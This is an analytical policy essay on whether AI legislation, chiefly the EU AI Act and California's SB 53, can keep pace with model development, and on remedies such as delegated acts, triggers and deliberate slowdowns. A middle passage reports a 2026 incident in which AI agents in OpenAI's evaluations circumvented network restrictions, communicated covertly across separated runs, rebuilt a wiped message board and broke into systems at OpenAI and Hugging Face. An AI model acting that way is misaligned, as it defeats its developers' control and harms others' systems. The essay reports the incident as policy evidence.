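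A rule that describes an effect on people may still need technical detail before companies can follow it. The high-risk requirements are also broadly worded, and new models did not force lawmakers to rewrite them, but their application was delayed because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A general rule leaves the technical detail to standards and guidelines, which can be late or go out of date. The bans and the disclosure duty needed less of this detail, since a company can tell users that they are talking to a machine without a new European standard.

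A single article of the Act covers both telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and marking synthetic content. The first takes one sentence, but adding a machine-readable mark to an image requires a technique that works and survives editing. The 2021 proposal required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require providers to add such marks. Lawmakers added that duty later and then gave providers of systems already on sale four extra months to comply.

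The bans' durability is also partly untested, because they have applied only since February 2025. A phrase that seems clear in a statute can turn out to be vague when a regulator applies it to a particular product.

### The 2026 ban on intimate images

The Act's original bans did not specifically cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, so lawmakers banned such systems in the Omnibus. In the recitals, lawmakers refer to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of these systems. The new ban began to apply 853 days after the Act entered into force.

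A general-purpose image model can produce these pictures even if its developer never intended it to, so lawmakers could not simply ban every system capable of making them. They distinguished between three situations:

- A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material.
- A provider may not sell any other system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it.
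- A person or company using a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

For intimate images of adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people but not cartoons. Developers may still build the underlying capability.

The wording has the features that helped the older provisions last. It describes an injury to a person and doesn't depend on a type of model or an amount of computation. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Providers will have to do more as safeguards improve, without another amendment.

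It is less clear that lawmakers were responding to a new use. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in 2019, before the Commission published its white paper. Later models made such images more realistic and much easier to produce, and the practice spread. The Commission could have proposed a ban in 2021, when the practice was less common. A list of banned uses can be incomplete even if every ban on it still works, so drafting the existing bans more carefully would not have fixed the omission.

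## Does a large count show that legislation is too slow?

A large count supports that conclusion only with the help of two further claims. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Several model generations appear between a law's proposal and its application.
2. Each generation changes what the law has to address.
3. Lawmakers can't adjust a law to those changes once they have drafted it.
4. So ordinary legislation is too slow for AI.

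The first premise is true of the AI Act under nearly any way of counting generations, and of most American laws if a generation means a new leading model or a doubling of capability. But by itself it does little to show that legislation is too slow. Car makers release new models every year, and speed limits still work because new cars are much like old ones for the purpose of limiting speed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. People who agree that legislation is too slow recommend quite different remedies. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislatures to start earlier by passing laws now for several possible futures, each taking effect only if its future arrives. For example, extra unemployment benefits would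 begin automatically if AI destroyed jobs.

Gary Marchant, who helped to popularise the pacing problem, prefers "soft law", meaning guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct that courts can't directly enforce. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. His evidence for soft law is mixed. He and a colleague collected 634 soft law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that anyone kept their promises. His example of success is stem cell research, where leading journals require scientists to follow agreed standards. AI companies don't depend on journals in that way, but he suggests that insurers could put similar pressure on them.

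Dickinson and Frazier (2025) agree with Skladany that AI moves faster than legislatures, but they draw almost the opposite lesson in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They expect lawmakers who hurry to get the details wrong, so they would leave most questions to the courts. All of these writers accept that AI moves faster, and a more accurate count wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Does each generation change what the law must address?

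The best-known objection to the second premise is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. A new model affects people mostly after firms, hospitals and public bodies have changed how they work in order to use it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In a survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted at most 3.5% of working hours.

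If they are right, lawmakers should count changes in use instead of releases. Suppose a recruitment company switches to a new model every two years. Between the AI Act's proposal and August 2026, it would have switched two or three times, while at least 18 models took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The models it didn't adopt would have made no difference to its job applicants.

The objection is weaker for consumer services. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, all of its users get the new one at once, without reorganising anything. A law on how chatbots treat children, for instance, may have to apply to each new model almost immediately.

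A more serious reply is that some dangerous capabilities need very few users. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 needed no users outside OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account that, from May to July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of the systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. One of the models involved was still unreleased, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

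Slow diffusion gave no protection here, because the harm came from the developer's own tests. The incident also shows how quickly a new capability can matter. Even at OpenAI, which built the agents, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

However, the damage was small, and breaking into another company's computers was already illegal. The incident is good evidence that a model can do harm before anyone adopts it, but weaker evidence that each new generation requires a new law. The second premise is therefore true for some risks and false for others. It is weakest for hiring and lending, where the strictest EU and Colorado rules apply, and strongest for cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents.

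Even for those risks, counting models overstates how often the law's subject changes. GPT-5 Pro took the ECI lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, which probably gave legislators no reason to act. The first model that can break into well-defended networks without help raises a new legal question, but later models with the same ability may not.

### Can general rules cope with new models?

One way to avoid amending a law is to make it technology-neutral, which means regulating a use or an effect without specifying the technology behind it. For example, the AI Act's definition of a safety component includes software whose failure would endanger people's health or safety. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as described in Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, this covers a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, because a failure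 could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The program is covered even if the manufacturer sold it only as a way to save gas, and regardless of whether it runs on an old algorithm or a new model.

A technology-neutral rule needs no updating when a new model appears, and the AI Act's oldest bans have lasted partly for that reason. The disadvantage is vagueness. Dickinson and Frazier point to the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Lawmakers clearly meant it to last, but courts have struggled to apply it to works people make with AI. In Europe, the AI Act's broad wording left much of the detail to technical standards, which were late.

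Existing liability law is also general, and legislators don't have to pass it again for AI. When an injured person sues, the court asks whether the product's design was defective, whether its warnings were adequate and whether anyone was negligent. Dickinson and Frazier argue that defamation law can also cover a company that keeps publishing statements it knows to be false, even if a language model wrote them. Dickinson argues more broadly that fraud counts as fraud whatever technology someone uses to commit it.

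Courts have already begun to apply these rules. In October 2024 the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. Seven months later, in May 2025, the judge issued a preliminary ruling that let most of her claims go ahead, including product liability claims. The ruling did not depend on an AI statute.

Liability mostly works after someone has been hurt, which is a serious limit if the possible harm is very large. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and no payment can undo a mass-casualty attack. Dickinson and Frazier accept that truly new, systemic risks may justify narrow and temporary statutes. Liability law can also need reform. The EU's product liability rules dated from 1985 and did not clearly cover software. The Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022, but the new rules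 apply only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the proposal.

### How the AI Act can be updated

The third premise is not true in general, because many laws include ways to change them. The AI Act has several, and California's SB 53 has a weaker one.

| Tool | What it can change | How long it takes | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the compute threshold | The threshold and other indicators of capability | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months | Review planned for 2026, no apparent change |
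| Delegated act on high-risk uses | Uses within eight listed areas | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months | None apparent |
| Code of practice | How companies can show that they comply | 7 to 9 months so far | Two published |
| Full review of the Act | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal | First reports due in 2028 and 2029 | Not yet due |
| California's review of SB 53's definitions | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a bill | Every year | First one due by 1 January 2027 |

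A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission consults national experts, adopts the text and sends it to Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect if neither objects within three months, though either can extend that period by another three. The initial three months is shorter than the 131 days the time horizon takes to double at METR's rate.

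*Article 51, EU AI Act* lets the Commission change the compute threshold and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ operations, three years after lawmakers agreed on it. At least 17 models took the ECI lead in that time. The Commission may have decided that no change was necessary, or it may have lacked the staff to make one. Slow legislation can't explain the apparent lack of change, because the Commission could have updated the threshold without a new law.

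The power to add high-risk uses is narrower. The Commission can add a use within one of eight areas, such as employment or migration, if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can't add a ninth area or a new ban. The Commission must consider every year whether the bans need changing, but Parliament and the Council added the 2026 ban on sexual images.

The Omnibus gave the Commission new delegated acts to write. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product safety law gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not also follow some of the AI Act's requirements. These acts are meant to remove duplication. Writing them will take staff time but won't make the law any more suited to new models.

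Codes of practice are soft law with some legal weight, because a company that follows one can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act. They have not been especially quick to produce. Experts began work on the code for general-purpose models at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published it 283 days later, a month longer than the whole Omnibus took. The code on marking AI-generated content took about seven months and was published on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the marking duty began.

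Guidelines can be late too. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but it released a draft 106 days later. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a senior official said more time was needed to provide legal certainty. Writing a clear rule takes time whether or not a parliament votes on it, so moving work from statutes into guidance saves less time than supporters of soft law suggest.

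The full reviews are even slower. Under the 2024 text, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to add new high-risk areas. If it proposed adding one that day and lawmakers moved as fast as they did on the Omnibus, the change would enter into force in April 2029.

### Triggers and expiry dates

Skladany's adaptive laws would avoid these procedures by specifying in advance what happens when AI reaches a certain point. A trigger would impose a duty all at once, while a sliding scale would make the duty stricter as models improved. For example, a legislature could ban developers from training models on research into people's psychological weaknesses once the models passed a chosen benchmark. Skladany notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar promises about their own models, but these are voluntary and carry no penalties.

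Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a trigger that stock exchanges already use. Trading stops when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide whether to halt it during a panic. This works because everyone can see the price and agree on it. AI capability is much harder to measure. The compute threshold, which is also a trigger, can rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

Lawmakers might not have had a better measure. METR published its time horizon method in 2025, four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Even if lawmakers had set a trigger at a horizon of 24 hours, METR's 2026 tasks could not have reliably shown when a model reached it. A company might also train a model to score just below a limit. Triggers are therefore most useful for things officials can already measure well, such as unemployment, and less useful for the capabilities that change fastest.

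Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses because lawmakers would have to show that a rule had worked before renewing it. But a sunset clause works badly when a law's duties apply only years after it enters into force. If the AI Act expired five years after entering into force, its high-risk duties for products would apply for only one year, from August 2028 to August 2029. Companies would have good reason to wait instead of preparing.

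None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States seems to have a general sunset clause, though some parts of them are temporary. Colorado's grace period for violators lasts until 2030. The European Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Dickinson and Frazier's other main tool, the sunrise clause, delays a law until regulators are ready to enforce it. The Commission's original plan for the Omnibus worked much the same way, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

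### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* reports a two-round "policy Delphi" that put these questions to 29 European experts in mid-2024. A policy Delphi is a survey designed to find the reasons for disagreement as well as any consensus. In the first round, 81% expected AI to outpace governments within a decade. Only about a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to prove future-proof as general-purpose systems became more capable.

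In the second round, eighteen people rated six options for keeping European AI law up to date. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so the highest possible score for an option was 90.

| Option | Total score | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 84% |
| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 71 | 78% |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 61% |
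| The risk-based approach | 65 | 61% |
| Technical standards written with industry | 64 | 55% |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision | 61 | 50% |

The study concludes that future-proof regulation depends more on enforcement and updating than on technical drafting. The claim about enforcement is well supported, but the gap between delegated acts (updating) and technology neutrality (drafting) is only six points, and two people could have closed it by changing their answers. Most of the panel still thought technology neutrality was important.

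Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round, and only two of those worked in industry. This may help explain why 80% of the experts in the second round opposed continuing to rely on self-regulation through standards and codes of practice. One of them said that AI companies had promised to give the British government early access to models for testing and then hadn't done so.

The panel's answers fit what happened afterwards fairly well. The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold since 2024, and the AI Office had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began. Extra staff would probably have helped more than a faster legislative procedure.

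### Are hasty laws worse than late ones?

A hasty law can do damage for a long time. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because companies organise themselves around them and then resist change. Their example is a Californian rule on furniture flammability that became a national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants into American homes before people understood the health risks. They also warn that requiring reports regulators can't evaluate produces paperwork without much oversight. Dickinson adds that large technology companies have the most influence over new rules, so a law meant to restrain them may protect them from smaller competitors.

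AI laws have so far been easier to change than this account predicts. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before anyone had to comply with it, and the EU changed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they applied. However, both changes mostly reduced or postponed companies' duties, as many businesses had asked. Tightening a hasty law may be harder than loosening one, but it is possible, since the EU's Omnibus also added a new ban.

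Delay also has drawbacks. Skladany argues that problems become harder to solve as they grow, partly because the people who profit from them gain the money to influence regulation. A participant in the Delphi survey similarly said that markets can settle into an unsafe state that governments then struggle to change. People are also harmed in the meantime. If a recruitment system unfairly rejects someone in 2026, a duty that starts in December 2027 doesn't help them.

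Some of a law's lead time isn't delay in this sense, because companies and authorities use it to prepare. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the postponement of the high-risk duties on those grounds in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The argument is reasonable as long as companies and authorities use the time to prepare. Many didn't finish preparing in the two years after the AI Act entered into force, so a longer period doesn't guarantee better preparation.

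The case for waiting depends on whether people can undo the harm. If a hiring tool is unfair, a regulator can order changes and a court can award compensation, so waiting a year for a well-designed rule may be worthwhile. Waiting is much riskier if a model could help someone cause a disaster. But lawmakers also know least about those dangers in advance, so a hasty law on them is more likely to be wrong.

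### Could AI development slow down instead?

If laws take too long compared with AI development, slowing that development would also narrow the gap. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow automated AI research if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

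In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies must slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He worried that a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. If so, the danger could arrive in less time than SB 53 took from introduction to application. This is one executive's guess, but it explains why he doesn't want to wait for legislation.

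His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are good subjects for research on those dangers, and he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

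Slowing down AI development would help quick legislatures much more than slow ones. An extra year would be enough to pass and apply another law like SB 53, which took 359 days. The Council and Parliament took 962 days to reach a deal on the AI Act, so two years would not have been enough. If companies slowed down enough to double METR's doubling time from 131 days to 262, SB 53's 359 days would contain 1.4 doublings instead of 2.7, but the 2,416 days from the AI Act's proposal to its first high-risk duties would still contain nine.

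Critics of the plan doubt that companies would slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects that the AI industry would be regulating itself, under rules that suit Anthropic. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He thinks that evaluators whom AI companies could dismiss, and who might earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, would soon apply for jobs at those companies.

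That is a strong objection to relying on the first step alone, but a weaker one to starting with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became compulsory only later.

The second step faces a different problem. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals without making the world safer, which is why the employees called for coordination in their statement. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Amodei accepts that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult and need government support. Slowing AI down could therefore require action from the same institutions he considers too slow.

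Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Even some supporters of the employees' statement had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder, but he signed because he thought a planned slowdown would be better than a panicked one.

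Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller step that needs no agreement between rivals. Each company would publish how long it takes to build a system and to check it. If build time fell while checking time stayed the same, outsiders could see that testing was falling behind, although publishing the numbers would not give anyone the power to stop a release.
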